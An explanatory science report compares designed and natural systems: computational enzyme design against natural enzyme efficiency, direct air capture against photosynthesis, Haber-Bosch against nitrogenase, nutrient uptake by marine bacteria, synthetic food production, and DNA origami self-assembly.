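Enzymes are catalysts, nearly all of them proteins, that speed up a reaction and are unchanged at the end of it. They allow a spider to turn flies into silk at body temperature. In 2025, researchers used a computer to design an enzyme that works about as fast as a typical natural one, though only on an easy reaction that no organism needs. The best natural enzymes are still roughly a thousand times more efficient, and most designed enzymes for harder reactions are slow.

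### How an enzyme speeds up a reaction

As a molecule reacts, it passes through a strained arrangement called the transition state, in which one bond may be half broken and another half formed. The transition state has more energy than the starting material or the product, so only the few molecules that gain enough energy from random collisions react. An enzyme has a pocket, called the active site, that fits the transition state better than it fits the starting molecule. For instance, if negative charge builds up on one atom as a bond breaks, the pocket may hold a positive charge next to that atom. The transition state then takes less energy to form, so more molecules reach it.

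A reaction's rate depends exponentially on its energy barrier. Lowering the barrier by 2.3 times the thermal energy makes the reaction ten times faster. Enzymes typically speed up reactions by a factor of 10^7 to 10^19, according to *Enzymes and Metabolic Pathways* (2022), so they lower the barrier by about 16 to 44 times the thermal energy. Binding the starting molecule tightly is not enough, because a pocket that binds the transition state equally well leaves the barrier unchanged.

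### The diffusion limit

Biochemists use two numbers to describe how fast an enzyme converts its substrate, the molecule it acts on. The first, kcat, is how many molecules one enzyme converts per second when it has all the substrate it can handle. The second, KM, is the substrate concentration at which the enzyme works at half that speed. At a substrate concentration [S], each enzyme converts kcat × [S] / (KM + [S]) molecules per second.

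When the substrate concentration [S] is much lower than KM, the rate per enzyme molecule is (kcat/KM) × [S]. The ratio kcat/KM is the enzyme's catalytic efficiency. At a substrate concentration of one micromolar, an enzyme with an efficiency of 10^5 per molar per second converts one molecule every ten seconds.

Catalytic efficiency (kcat/KM) has a ceiling, because an enzyme can't convert molecules faster than it meets them. In the standard model, substrate binds with a rate constant k1, then either leaves at a rate k−1 or reacts at a rate kcat. KM equals (k−1 + kcat)/k1, as *Optimization of enzyme parameters for fermentative production of biorenewable fuels and chemicals* explains, so kcat/KM equals k1 × kcat/(k−1 + kcat). The fraction kcat/(k−1 + kcat) is the share of bound molecules that react before they escape. It can't exceed 1, so kcat/KM can't exceed k1.

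*Enzymes and Metabolic Pathways* estimates that k1, the rate constant for an enzyme binding its substrate, can reach at most 10^8 to 10^9 per molar per second. If every collision led to binding, small molecules diffusing through water would bind at 10^10 to 10^11. The higher figure assumes an enzyme 100 times as wide as its substrate, but an enzyme of 300 amino acids is only about six times as wide as a glucose molecule, so the lower figure is more plausible. Binding is slower still because many collisions happen at the wrong angle and the crowded interior of a cell slows diffusion at least tenfold, though electrical attraction can pull some substrates in.

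A few enzymes work about as efficiently as diffusion allows, and textbooks call them catalytically perfect. A table from CSBSJU, a pair of colleges in Minnesota, lists an efficiency (kcat/KM) of 2.4 × 10^8 for triosephosphate isomerase, which helps break down sugar. The kcat and KM in the table give only 9 × 10^6, and the higher figure appears to count only the substrate in a form the enzyme can use, about 4% of the total. Carbonic anhydrase, which combines carbon dioxide with water, converts a million molecules per second and has an efficiency of 8 × 10^7. Fumarase converts only 800 per second but is twice as efficient as carbonic anhydrase, because its KM is 2,400 times lower.

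### Most natural enzymes are far from perfect

In the 1970s, the biochemists John Albery and Jeremy Knowles argued from the efficiency of triosephosphate isomerase that evolution had perfected many enzymes. Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues tested that claim against several thousand published values in their 2011 paper *The moderately efficient enzyme*. The typical enzyme converts about 10 molecules per second and has an efficiency (kcat/KM) of about 10^5 M^-1 s^-1, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times below the diffusion limit. About 60% of enzymes have efficiencies between 10^3 and 10^6 M^-1 s^-1, according to BioNumbers' *Median kcat/KM number for the entire data set of enzymes and natural substrates*.

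Natural selection often does little to improve an enzyme further. An enzyme usually works in a chain of reactions, and once it no longer limits the chain, making it faster barely changes the output. In *Resource uptake and the evolution of moderately efficient enzymes*, Labourel and Rajon modeled organisms competing for food and found that selection on enzymes was strong only up to a certain level of efficiency. Consistent with this explanation, enzymes in a cell's central metabolism are on average about 30 times as efficient as those in side branches, where speed should matter less.

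Substrate is often plentiful, too. In growing *E. coli*, about 60% of the substrates that researchers measured were more than ten times as concentrated as the KM of the enzymes that use them. Under those conditions kcat/KM hardly matters, and only a higher kcat would speed up the enzyme. This makes it harder to explain why kcat is also low, typically 10 per second when a million seems physically possible. A faster enzyme would let the cell make less protein, which takes a lot of energy and material to make. *Enzymes and Metabolic Pathways* calls the low efficiency of enzymes a major unsolved mystery.

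A designed catalyst needs an efficiency (kcat/KM) of about 10^5 M^-1 s^-1 to match a typical enzyme, and a thousand times that to match the best.

### The Kemp elimination

Much of the history of enzyme design concerns one test reaction, the Kemp elimination. In this reaction, a chemical group called a base pulls a proton off a carbon atom in a small ring-shaped molecule, and the ring opens. No known enzyme evolved to do this, so designers cannot copy one.

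The reaction is easy enough that serum albumin, a blood protein with an unrelated function, catalyzes it about once every 100 seconds, according to *De novo active sites for resurrected Precambrian enzymes*. Catalyzing it well is harder because, according to *Enzyme Enhancement Through Computational Stability Design Targeting NMR-Determined Catalytic Hotspots*, the transition state is so similar to the substrate that it is difficult for a pocket to bind one more tightly than the other.

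In 2008, David Baker's group at the University of Washington and its collaborators calculated an ideal arrangement of chemical groups around the transition state. They searched known proteins for pockets that could hold this arrangement, then redesigned the surrounding amino acids. *Recent advances in rational approaches for enzyme engineering* reports that 8 of the 59 designs worked. The most active, KE59, had an efficiency of only 163.

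Laboratory evolution greatly improved these enzymes. Researchers mutate an enzyme's gene, test many variants, keep the best and repeat. After 16 rounds, KE59 reached 600,000. A later design, HG3, went from 430 to 230,000 in 17 rounds, and its kcat rose from 0.68 to 700 per second, according to *Use of an Improved Matching Algorithm to Select Scaffolds for Enzyme Design*.

By about 2013, some artificial enzymes for the Kemp elimination were better than the typical natural enzyme, but most of their activity came from random mutation and screening rather than design. The designers' main problem was precision. Moving a catalytic group by a few tenths of an angstrom, much less than the width of an atom, can make an enzyme orders of magnitude slower.

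*Complete computational design of high-efficiency Kemp elimination enzymes* (Listov, Vos and colleagues, 2025) describes enzymes that reached similar efficiency without laboratory evolution. The researchers combined fragments of related natural proteins into thousands of new backbones, then used software to make the proteins more stable and fit the catalytic groups into each backbone. Of the 73 designs they tested, only three worked, and the best had an efficiency of 210.

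A second round of calculations changed five to eight amino acids in the active sites of two of these designs. The best of the 18 variants tested had an efficiency of 12,700 and a kcat of 2.85 per second. For nearly two decades, designers had assumed they needed a flat, ring-shaped amino acid to hold the substrate. Replacing that amino acid with leucine, which has no ring, raised the efficiency to 123,000 and the kcat to 30 per second. The resulting enzyme is about as efficient as the typical natural one and three times as fast when substrate is plentiful. The group tested fewer than 100 proteins to find it.

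### Enzymes designed with AI

Other groups use AI to generate an entire protein around an active site. RFdiffusion, a program from Baker's group, starts with randomly placed amino acids and gradually arranges them into a plausible protein that holds the chosen catalytic groups in position.

*Computational design of serine hydrolases* (2025), by Lauko, Pellock and colleagues, describes enzymes designed for a reaction with several steps. Serine hydrolases cut ester bonds. A serine in the enzyme attacks the ester, releasing one part of the molecule. The other part stays attached to the enzyme until a water molecule frees it. In the first two rounds, 12 of 321 designs cut the ester, but each copy of the enzyme worked about once and then got stuck. The group added more of the catalytic groups that natural serine hydrolases use and checked by computer that the active site would keep its shape after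 the first cut. Two of the next 132 designs could repeat the reaction.

After further redesign, the best enzyme in a final batch of 85 had an efficiency (kcat/KM) of 220,000, about twice that of a typical natural enzyme. Its efficiency was high because its KM was extremely low, but its kcat was only 0.057 per second, or about one reaction every 18 seconds. Listov and colleagues argue that results like this show more skill at designing substrate binding than at designing catalysis.

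Which enzyme is faster depends on the substrate concentration. With very scarce substrate, Lauko's enzyme would work nearly twice as fast as Listov's. At one millimolar, Listov's would be about 400 times as fast, though on an easier reaction. *How far can you go?* points out that manufacturers care more about kcat because they usually supply plenty of substrate. They don't necessarily need a very high kcat, either. The enzyme used to make the diabetes drug sitagliptin converts only about 25 molecules per second, even after laboratory evolution improved it many thousandfold.

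Designs from 2026 have needed less testing. *Computational design of metallohydrolases* (2026) introduces RFdiffusion2, which needs less detailed instructions about where the catalytic groups belong. Researchers used it to design zinc-containing enzymes that cut esters. The best of the first 96 had an efficiency of 16,000, and a later design reached 53,000. Rohith Krishna, one of the researchers, told Chemistry World that they're "not the best enzymes that have ever existed in nature," but placed them within the natural range. Rosetta Commons' *A Zero-Shot Approach to de novo Metalloenzyme Design* (2026) reports that a team from Stanford and EPFL in Switzerland tested only three designs and found what was then the most efficient designed hydrolase.

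The most important result of the year may be on a much harder reaction. Proteases cut the peptide bonds that hold proteins together, which typically last for centuries in plain water. Chen and Wu (2026), in *Computational design of metalloproteases*, report that 36% of 135 designs cut their targets, and that the best enzymes sped up the reaction by a factor of up to 10^10. At that rate, an enzyme makes roughly one cut every few seconds, which is probably still slower than the typical natural enzyme, but organisms do need to break this bond.

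| Enzyme | Origin | kcat (per second) | kcat/KM (per molar per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triosephosphate isomerase | Natural | 4,300 | 240,000,000 |
| Carbonic anhydrase | Natural | 1,000,000 | 83,000,000 |
| Typical enzyme | Natural | 10 | 100,000 |
| HG3, Kemp elimination | Computer design | 0.68 | 430 |
| HG3 after 17 rounds | Laboratory evolution | 700 | 230,000 |
| Listov's best, Kemp elimination | Computer design | 30 | 123,000 |
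| Lauko's best, ester cutting | AI design | 0.057 | 220,000 |
| Zinc hydrolase, ester cutting | AI design | – | 53,000 |

### How much of the gap has closed

Designers have caught up with the typical natural enzyme on the Kemp elimination. Listov's enzyme is within 2% of the natural median that Ai, Arnold and colleagues (2026) use as a benchmark in *Protein engineering*. They conclude that computer-designed enzymes still fall short of natural ones in both kcat and efficiency, which is true of most designs.

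The Kemp elimination is also a favorable case, because chemists have studied it for decades. *Bridging Algorithms and Biocatalysis* notes that design works best for reactions that researchers already understand in detail. Even then, designers often cannot tell which of their proteins will work before testing them. *Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding* describes good enzymes for two other reactions, found by testing fewer than 100 proteins in all. However, the computer's ranking of the candidates was almost unrelated to their measured activity.

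Laboratory evolution gives some clues to what the design calculations leave out. Bhattacharya, Adornato and colleagues (2026), in *Interplay of stability and dynamics in the optimization of a highly proficient de novo enzyme*, examined a designed protein before and after two rounds of evolution. The original design had considered only the transition state, so the substrate moved too much in the pocket. In the most evolved version, most of the protein became more rigid when it bound a molecule resembling the transition state, while a section near the entrance became more flexible. The whole protein affected the reaction rate, not just the pocket that designers had concentrated on.

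Natural enzymes also have to work as part of a cell. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis has an enzyme, chorismate mutase, that is slow by itself and speeds up when it joins a partner protein. The partner responds to the amino acids that the enzyme's pathway makes, which lets the cell cut production when it has enough. *Evolving the naturally compromised chorismate mutase from Mycobacterium tuberculosis to top performance* reports an evolved version that is fast without the partner. For a cell that needs this control, a higher kcat alone would not make up for losing it.

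An enzyme in a cell also has to pick out its substrate from thousands of other molecules. A survey of about 250 natural enzymes in *E. coli* suggested an average error rate of 0.5%. Designers usually test an enzyme on one or a few substrates in a clean solution, so the results are a poor guide to how it would behave in a cell. Chen and Wu's proteases are an advance because they can select particular human proteins involved in disease.

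Complicated active sites also remain difficult to design. *Complex enzyme active site scaffolding by iteratively detuned catalytic guidance* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) singles out sites that combine several catalytic amino acids with helper molecules and more than one substrate. Nitrogenase, which bacteria use to split nitrogen molecules from the air, is a much more elaborate example, with several clusters of metal atoms.

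One clear advantage of design is that it can target reactions that living organisms never needed. *Design-Evolution Synergy Enables New-to-Nature Enzyme Chemistry* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how combining design with laboratory evolution produced enzymes that build ring-shaped molecules common in drugs, using a reaction unknown in nature.

### Metal catalysts

All these designed enzymes depend heavily on biology. Listov's enzyme contains pieces of natural proteins, Lauko's uses a natural set of catalytic groups, and bacteria make both enzymes. The main fully synthetic alternative is the metal catalyst, which the chemical industry uses on an enormous scale.

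Metal catalysts last much longer than enzymes and work over a much wider range of conditions. The platinum and palladium in a car's catalytic converter work at several hundred degrees and usually last for years. Listov's enzyme with an efficiency of 12,700 is unusually stable for a protein, but it unfolds at about 86°C. Removing its catalytic base destroyed its activity but raised the unfolding temperature above 100°C, because a charged group buried inside a protein makes it less stable.

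Natural enzymes are usually better than designed catalysts at acting on one particular molecule, or one bond within it, and they do this in water at mild temperatures. But they seldom suit industrial conditions without modification, as *Resolution of physics and deep learning-based protein engineering filters* points out. A cell can use enzymes that last only a few days because it constantly makes new ones, but a factory has to pay for each replacement and may have to stop production to install it.

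## Can industry gather dilute carbon and nitrogen as well as plants and microbes do?

A cell needs carbon and nitrogen to keep making new enzymes. Carbon dioxide makes up about 0.04% of the air. Nitrogen gas makes up 78%, but it is so unreactive that most organisms cannot use it. The best industrial processes now collect both with less energy than plants and microbes need. However, industry has to manufacture its equipment, while organisms grow theirs from the carbon and nitrogen they collect.

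### The minimum work of capturing carbon dioxide

Gases mix by themselves, so separating them takes work. If carbon dioxide makes up a fraction x of the air, extracting it as pure gas at atmospheric pressure is like compressing it from x atmospheres to one. The minimum work per mole is RT ln(1/x), where R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 25°C, RT is 2.48 kilojoules per mole. At a concentration of 425 parts per million, ln(1/x) is 7.76, so the minimum is about 19 kilojoules per mole, or 120 kilowatt-hours per tonne of carbon dioxide.

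This minimum applies only to the first carbon dioxide removed. The rest becomes more dilute and takes more energy to separate, so the average for removing three-quarters of the carbon dioxide is about 130 kilowatt-hours per tonne. Herzog, Morris and colleagues give 133 in *Getting real about capturing carbon from the air*.

The minimum work needed to capture carbon dioxide rises only with the logarithm of its dilution. The gas is roughly a hundred times more concentrated in power station exhaust than in air, but capturing it from air takes only about three times as much work in theory. The volume of air is a bigger problem. Herzog and colleagues estimate that a capture plant has to process about 1.8 million cubic metres of air to collect one tonne of carbon dioxide. One proposed design would collect a million tonnes a year through an opening about three storeys high and three miles long.

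### Direct air capture plants

The Swiss company Climeworks runs two direct air capture facilities in Iceland, Orca and Mammoth. Fans blow air through containers of a solid material that binds carbon dioxide. When the material is full, the container closes, and a vacuum and heat of about 100°C release the gas. The facility dissolves the gas in water and pumps it underground, where it reacts with basalt and turns to stone within about two years.

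According to Herzog and colleagues, the best processes use about eight times the minimum work, or the equivalent of 1.2 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne once compression is included. Mammoth used far more in 2025. *Climeworks Mammoth Facility Output Audit Report* (Hardwick, Nesbitt and Hansen, 2025) found that it captured 442 tonnes in six months, using 4,822 megawatt-hours of electricity and 12,713 of heat, or 10.9 and 28.8 per tonne. Even an ideal engine on a cold Icelandic day could turn only about a quarter of the heat, at 100°C, into work, so Mammoth used the equivalent of about 18 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne, or 140 times the minimum.

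Those figures come from a troubled facility and include water treatment and storage. Mammoth had only 12 of its planned 72 containers, so its shared equipment probably used a lot of energy for each tonne captured. Latitude Media's *On the ground at Climeworks biggest DAC project* reports that Climeworks stopped adding containers because the first ones performed worse than the prototypes.

Mammoth has since improved. *Climeworks Mammoth* (Jendrischik, 2026) reports that the plant removed 675 tonnes in the first half of 2026 after subtracting its own emissions, up from 119 a year earlier. Two rebuilt containers had each captured 1.37 tonnes a day for six months, meeting the original target, but the whole plant was still at about 6% of its planned net output. Its energy use per tonne has probably fallen too, but *Climeworks Mammoth Facility Output Audit Report* (Hardwick and Chatterton, 2026)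 redacts the energy figures for September and October 2025.

Direct air capture with storage removed about 1,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide worldwide in 2025, according to *Current levels of CDR* (Smith, Grassi and colleagues, 2026). New and replanted forests remove about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, or 1.5 million times as much. The comparison somewhat favors forests, because the forest estimate leaves out carbon that fires and droughts can return to the air. The direct air capture figure is also gross, and estimates of net removal at the Orca and Mammoth plants range from 23% to 90% of the carbon dioxide captured.

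A much larger plant, Occidental Petroleum's Stratos in Texas, may soon raise the total. Hiar (2026), in *World's largest carbon removal plant to open at the end of 2026*, reports that it should capture up to 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In August the company expected to start it at the end of 2026, two years late.

### How plants capture carbon

A leaf collects carbon dioxide without a fan. Air drifts in through its pores, and the carbon dioxide dissolves in the wet cells inside. An enzyme called Rubisco then attaches it to a five-carbon sugar. The product splits into two three-carbon molecules, which the cell uses to make other sugars and to regenerate the five-carbon one. Sunlight provides the ATP and energetic electrons that power the cycle.

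Rubisco is slow. *Exploring molecular evolution of Rubisco in C3 and CAM Orchidaceae and Bromeliaceae* reports on orchid enzymes that convert about 2.5 to 3.7 molecules per second when carbon dioxide is plentiful, compared with about 10 for a typical enzyme. But their catalytic efficiency is about 2 × 10^5 per molar per second, twice the typical value. Rubisco is therefore fairly ordinary for an enzyme, and its bad reputation comes partly from the importance of its job. Plants make up for its slowness by producing a lot of it, up to half of the soluble protein in some leaves.

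Rubisco's other weakness is that it reacts with oxygen, which is about 500 times as abundant in air as carbon dioxide. The plant has to recycle the resulting compound, which uses energy and releases some of the carbon it had captured. At 25°C, roughly one in every four or five of Rubisco's reactions is with oxygen. *Photorespiratory Engineering from an Evolutionary Perspective* explains that Rubisco, unlike most enzymes, distinguishes between the gases less by how well they fit than by how easily each reacts with the activated sugar. Changing the enzyme to reject oxygen can therefore affect other steps of the reaction.

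The evidence that a more selective Rubisco must be slower, as biologists long thought, now looks weaker. Related plants have similar enzymes because they inherited them from the same ancestor, so counting each species as an independent example exaggerates the pattern. *Rubisco Adaptation Is More Limited by Phylogenetic Constraint Than by Catalytic Trade-off* corrected for this and found that the strongest remaining trade-off was between speed and how tightly the enzyme binds carbon dioxide, where one explained only 21–37% of the variation in the other. Some algae have highly selective Rubiscos with less loss of speed, according to *Red Rubiscos and opportunities for engineering green plants*.

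Slow evolution may limit Rubisco more than chemistry does. *Rubisco is evolving for improved catalytic efficiency and CO2 assimilation in plants* found that the gene for Rubisco's larger protein has changed more slowly than over 98% of the other sequences it examined. Plant Rubisco may therefore have room for improvement, though trade-offs remain.

Some plants limit Rubisco's reactions with oxygen by concentrating carbon dioxide around it. In maize and sugarcane, an enzyme that does not react with oxygen captures carbon in the leaf's outer cells. The plant then moves the carbon to inner cells and releases it around Rubisco as carbon dioxide, at perhaps ten times the usual concentration. This lets the plant use a faster, less selective Rubisco. The process uses about two extra ATP per molecule of carbon dioxide, or 100 kilojoules per mole. That is about 17 times the minimum of 5.7 kilojoules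 per mole for a tenfold increase in concentration, which makes it less efficient than the best direct air capture. The plants still benefit because the higher concentration prevents most of the reactions with oxygen.

Photosynthesis also wastes most of the sunlight. Turning a mole of carbon dioxide into sugar stores about 480 kilojoules and takes at least eight moles of photons, which carry about 1,400 kilojoules if they are red, so the conversion could be at most 34% efficient in red light. But plants cannot use about half of sunlight because of its wavelengths, and leaves reflect some of the rest. Plants also burn part of their sugar to stay alive, and in bright sun they absorb more light than they can process. The theoretical maximum for a whole plant is about 4.6%, or 6% for plants like maize that concentrate carbon dioxide. Good field crops reach 1–2% over a growing season, compared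 with about 20% for a solar panel.

At 1–2% efficiency, a crop needs 150 to 300 megawatt-hours of sunlight to capture a tonne of carbon dioxide. Solar panels could run the best capture process on about 6 megawatt-hours of sunlight. The crop also turns the carbon dioxide into plant matter holding about 3 megawatt-hours of fuel, while the machine produces only a gas. But even if the machine had to supply those 3 megawatt-hours as well, it would need much less sunlight than the crop, unless converting the gas to fuel were extremely wasteful.

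Machines also need less land than crops. A very productive crop makes about 20 tonnes of dry matter per hectare per year, which contains the carbon from 33 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Capturing a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would therefore take about 300 square kilometres of crops. Herzog and colleagues cite estimates of 1 to 7 square kilometres for a capture facility of that capacity, and the solar panels to run it would cover roughly another 14.

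Plants have the advantage because their collectors take so little to build. A maize seed weighing about a third of a gram grows in four months into a plant with a few hundred grams of dry matter, nearly all of it from air and water. A capture facility needs steel, concrete, fans and a supply of sorbent before it collects anything. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the best process would cost $120 per tonne, but Herzog and colleagues cite total costs of $200 to $1,000. Equipment accounts for much of the difference.

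### Haber-Bosch and nitrogenase

Nitrogen is easy to get from air, which is mostly nitrogen, but the triple bond between the two atoms of each molecule is hard to break. Fertilizer factories break it with the Haber-Bosch process, which passes nitrogen and hydrogen over an iron catalyst at 400–500°C and at least 100 times atmospheric pressure to make ammonia. Bacteria break it with the enzyme nitrogenase at ordinary temperature and pressure.

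Nitrogenase works under mild conditions, but it uses a lot of energy. It needs eight electrons and 16 ATP for each nitrogen molecule. One component of the enzyme passes the electrons to the other component one at a time, breaking down two ATP for each. Six of the electrons go into two molecules of ammonia, and the other two make a molecule of hydrogen, which some bacteria can partly recover.

Sugar and natural gas can be compared by the energy they release when burned. Microbes need eight electrons and 16 ATP to fix one molecule of nitrogen (N₂). Fully breaking down one glucose molecule yields 24 electrons, so supplying eight requires a third of a glucose molecule. A cell that instead uses glucose to make ATP gets about 30 per molecule, so making 16 takes a little over half a molecule. The total is 0.87 glucose molecules, or about 2,500 kilojoules per mole of N₂. The best Haber-Bosch plants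 use about 28 gigajoules of natural gas per tonne of ammonia, or 950 kilojoules per mole of N₂.

| Route from nitrogen gas to ammonia | Energy (kilojoules per mole of nitrogen gas) |
|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum, starting from nitrogen and water | 680 |
| Haber-Bosch, best natural gas plants | 950 |
| Haber-Bosch, if crops absorb only half the fertilizer | 1,900 |
| Nitrogenase, ideal use of sugar | 2,500 |
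| Nitrogenase in a legume's roots | About 6,700 |

The last row uses a typical estimate that a legume, such as a pea or soybean, uses about 6 grams of carbon for each gram of nitrogen, though measurements vary widely. This includes the carbon used to grow and maintain the root nodules where the bacteria live. The table leaves out the energy for building factories and for transporting and spreading fertilizer, but that energy would have to be very large to reverse the result.

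Microbes do not use less energy than factories to make ammonia. Hydrogen and nitrogen release energy when they form ammonia, but both systems use energy to make the reaction go fast enough. A factory uses heat and pressure, and it can recover much of the heat. Nitrogenase, the microbe's enzyme, uses ATP, whose energy it cannot recover.

Nitrogenase is better suited to supplying individual plants. A bacterium can make ammonia inside a root, in the amounts the plant needs and without pipes or trucks, while a Haber-Bosch factory is economical only on a large scale. Roughly half of the nitrogen that farmers apply to fields escapes into water and air. Factories also release a great deal of carbon dioxide when they make hydrogen from natural gas, but this carbon dioxide is concentrated enough to be much easier to capture than carbon dioxide from the air. Reuters' *Europe's largest carbon capture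 facility opens in Netherlands* (2026) reports that equipment at Yara's site in Sluiskil will capture 800,000 tonnes a year, more than 500 times the amount captured by all direct air capture with storage in 2025.

### Giving cereals their own nitrogen

Wheat, rice and maize cannot form the nodules that supply legumes with nitrogen. Moving nitrogenase, the enzyme that fixes nitrogen, into their cells is hard because the enzyme needs a cluster of iron, sulfur and molybdenum that takes many genes to build. Oxygen also destroys nitrogenase, and photosynthesis produces oxygen.

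At least one complex cell, the ocean alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii*, can fix nitrogen with a part of its own. In 2024, a team that included Tyler Coale and Jonathan Zehr of the University of California, Santa Cruz, reported that a bacterium living inside the alga had become an organelle, or a permanent component of the cell. Biologists had considered it a separate organism. X-ray images showed that it divides in step with the rest of the cell, and it imports proteins encoded by the alga's genes. The team named it the nitroplast. It is a useful model for engineers, but the partnership probably began about 100 million years ago, which gives little reason to expect a quick copy.

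By 2025, researchers had made some working components of nitrogenase in plants but had not produced a cereal that could fix its own nitrogen with the complete enzyme. Other groups are trying to recreate the partnership between legumes and bacteria, which requires plant cells to let the right bacteria in while still fighting off infections. In 2025, a group at Aarhus University in Denmark found that changing two amino acids could switch a receptor from triggering defenses to accepting the bacteria. A similar change to a barley receptor also worked when the group tested it in a legume. Barley would still need to grow nodules and feed the bacteria inside them.

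A less ambitious approach is to encourage bacteria around the roots. Some traditional maize from the Sierra Mixe in Mexico drips a sugary gel from its above-ground roots, and bacteria in the gel fix nitrogen. A 2018 study estimated that the maize gets 29–82% of its nitrogen from the air this way. Companies already sell edited bacteria that live on the roots of ordinary maize, but they replace only part of the fertilizer.

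A cereal that fixed its own nitrogen would have to use some of its sugar to do so. If it used as much as legumes do, it might yield less grain than a well-fertilized crop, so farmers who cannot afford fertilizer would probably benefit most.

### Growing in nearly empty water

In much of the open ocean, nutrients such as ammonium and phosphate are present at nanomolar concentrations, or about one molecule for every 50 billion molecules of water. Bacteria survive there on the nutrients that diffuse to them.

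The maximum supply can be calculated by treating the cell as a sphere of radius a that absorbs every nutrient molecule it touches. The nutrient concentration is zero at the cell's surface and c far away. In a steady state, the same number of molecules per second, J, must pass inward through every larger sphere centered on the cell. A sphere of radius r has an area of 4πr², so J equals 4πr²D times the slope of the concentration at r, where D measures how fast the nutrient diffuses. Adding up the slope from the cell's surface outward gives J = 4πDac.

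For a cell with a radius of 0.25 micrometres, a concentration of 1 nanomolar and a D of 10^-9 square metres per second, this comes to about 1,900 molecules per second. A cell that small might contain 100 million nitrogen atoms. If each molecule supplied one nitrogen atom, the cell could collect enough for a second cell in about 15 hours.

Small size is essential here. A cell's food supply grows in proportion to its radius, but its volume grows with the cube of the radius, so a cell ten times as wide gets only a hundredth as much food per unit of volume. *Pelagibacter*, one of the most abundant organisms in the ocean, is also one of the smallest.

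A cell can take up nutrients efficiently even if transporters, the proteins that bring them in, cover only a small part of its surface. In 1977, the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell showed that a cell of radius a with N absorbing patches of radius s collects a fraction Ns/(Ns + πa) of what it would collect if its whole surface were absorbing. For a cell with a radius of about 250 nanometres, about 800 patches of radius 1 nanometre would collect half the maximum while covering only 0.3% of the surface. A molecule that misses a patch usually bumps into the cell many more times before it drifts away, so it has a good chance of hitting another.

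The cell also has to keep its nutrients much more concentrated than they are in the surrounding water. By the same formula as for carbon dioxide, a millionfold increase in concentration takes at least 34 kilojoules per mole, less than the energy from one ATP per molecule. Many transporters use about two ATP, roughly three times the minimum energy.

A plastic bead the size of a bacterium, with the same number of binding sites, would at first collect molecules just as quickly. But the bead would fill up, and someone would have to retrieve it from the sea. Engineers face this problem when extracting uranium from seawater, where its concentration is about 14 nanomolar. Specially coated fibers typically collect a few grams of uranium per kilogram of fiber in about eight weeks. The comparison with a bacterium is rough, because uranium is hard to collect when other metals compete for the same binding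 sites. But a bacterium can gather enough material to double its mass in a day or so, and each doubling produces another collector.

### Making food without plants

Engineers have tried to improve on photosynthesis by designing new chemical pathways. In 2016, Tobias Erb's group in Germany built the CETCH cycle, which uses 17 enzymes to turn carbon dioxide into a simple organic acid in a test tube. It replaces Rubisco with an enzyme that can work more than ten times as fast and does not react with oxygen. Most of the enzymes came from existing organisms, and the group redesigned some of them. Per milligram of protein, the cycle captured carbon at least as fast as natural cycles do in cell extracts. In 2020, the group powered it with light by adding membranes from spinach.

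In 2021, a Chinese group led by Yanhe Ma made starch from carbon dioxide. A metal catalyst first combined carbon dioxide with hydrogen to make methanol, and enzymes then built the methanol into starch. The route took 11 main steps and ran about 8.5 times as fast as starch production in maize for the same mass of catalyst. But it used purified carbon dioxide and relied on enzymes from bacteria, whereas maize takes carbon dioxide from the air and makes its own enzymes.

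The new pathways can also be added to living plants. In 2025, researchers in Taiwan added a second carbon-capturing cycle to thale cress, a small weed often used in laboratories, and the plants grew two to three times as heavy as normal. No one yet knows whether crops in a field would respond the same way.

Commercial producers have mostly skipped photosynthesis and used electricity to make food for microbes. The Finnish company Solar Foods splits water to make hydrogen, which it feeds to bacteria along with carbon dioxide and ammonia. It then dries the bacteria into a powder that is about two-thirds protein. Its first factory, which opened in 2024, can make about 160 tonnes a year. Solar panels capture sunlight more efficiently than plants do, and a 2021 analysis estimated that using them to power this kind of production could yield about ten times as much protein as soybeans on the same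 land.

Fat is the main food that industry can make without any biological parts. German chemists made edible fat from coal during the Second World War, and the American company Savor now makes fats from simple gases using heat and pressure. Fat is an easy case because it consists mostly of plain carbon chains and contains no nitrogen. A protein consists of up to 20 kinds of amino acid in a particular order, and making one in bulk still requires cells.

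## Can self-assembling parts build anything as complex as an embryo does?

An embryo builds a body without anyone putting its parts in place. Engineers can also make more than 30,000 different strands of DNA assemble themselves, but the resulting structures are tiny. One of the heaviest, a flat sheet two micrometres wide, weighs about a hundredth as much as an *E. coli* cell. An embryo can build on a much larger scale because its cells multiply, signal to one another and correct many of their mistakes.

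### Folding a strand of DNA

Two strands of DNA stick together if their sequences match, so an engineer can decide which pieces will join by choosing their sequences. Rothemund (2006), in *Folding DNA to create nanoscale shapes and patterns*, used this to fold one long strand, the scaffold, with more than 200 short ones, called staples. Each staple matches separate stretches of the scaffold and pulls them together. The method, DNA origami, has five design steps:

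1. The designer fills the desired shape with parallel rows, each standing for a DNA double helix.
2. The designer draws a path for the scaffold, back and forth through every row.
3. A computer program works out staples that pair with the scaffold in one row and cross into the next, which ties the rows together.
4. The program moves some of the crossings slightly to reduce strain, because twisted strands in neighboring rows meet only at certain points.
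5. The program merges short staples into longer ones, which bind more tightly.

Rothemund used the 7,249-base genome of a virus as the scaffold. He mixed it with about 100 copies of each staple per scaffold, heated the mixture to 95°C and cooled it to 20°C over about two hours. This produced billions of copies of a shape roughly 100 nanometres across.

About 90% of the rectangles were well formed, with no hole or dent wider than 15 nanometres. Triangles with reinforced corners were well formed 88% of the time, compared with less than 1% for triangles whose corners were held by single bonds. When Rothemund supplied only one copy of each staple per scaffold, fewer than 1% of the structures were rectangular. Extra staples do little harm because they match the scaffold and not one another.

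The length of the scaffold limits an origami to about 5 megadaltons, or 5 million times the mass of a hydrogen atom. That is roughly twice the mass of a bacterial ribosome.

### Larger structures

DNA bricks are short strands, each with four sections that match sections of neighboring bricks, so they interlock without a scaffold. In *Programmable self-assembly of three-dimensional nanostructures from 10,000 unique components* (2017), Ong, Hanikel and colleagues lengthened the bricks from 32 bases to 52, which made structures form faster. Their largest block with no repeated parts contains 33,511 different strands, weighs 536 megadaltons and measures a little over 100 nanometers on each side. They also made a cavity in the shape of a teddy bear by leaving selected bricks out of a smaller block.

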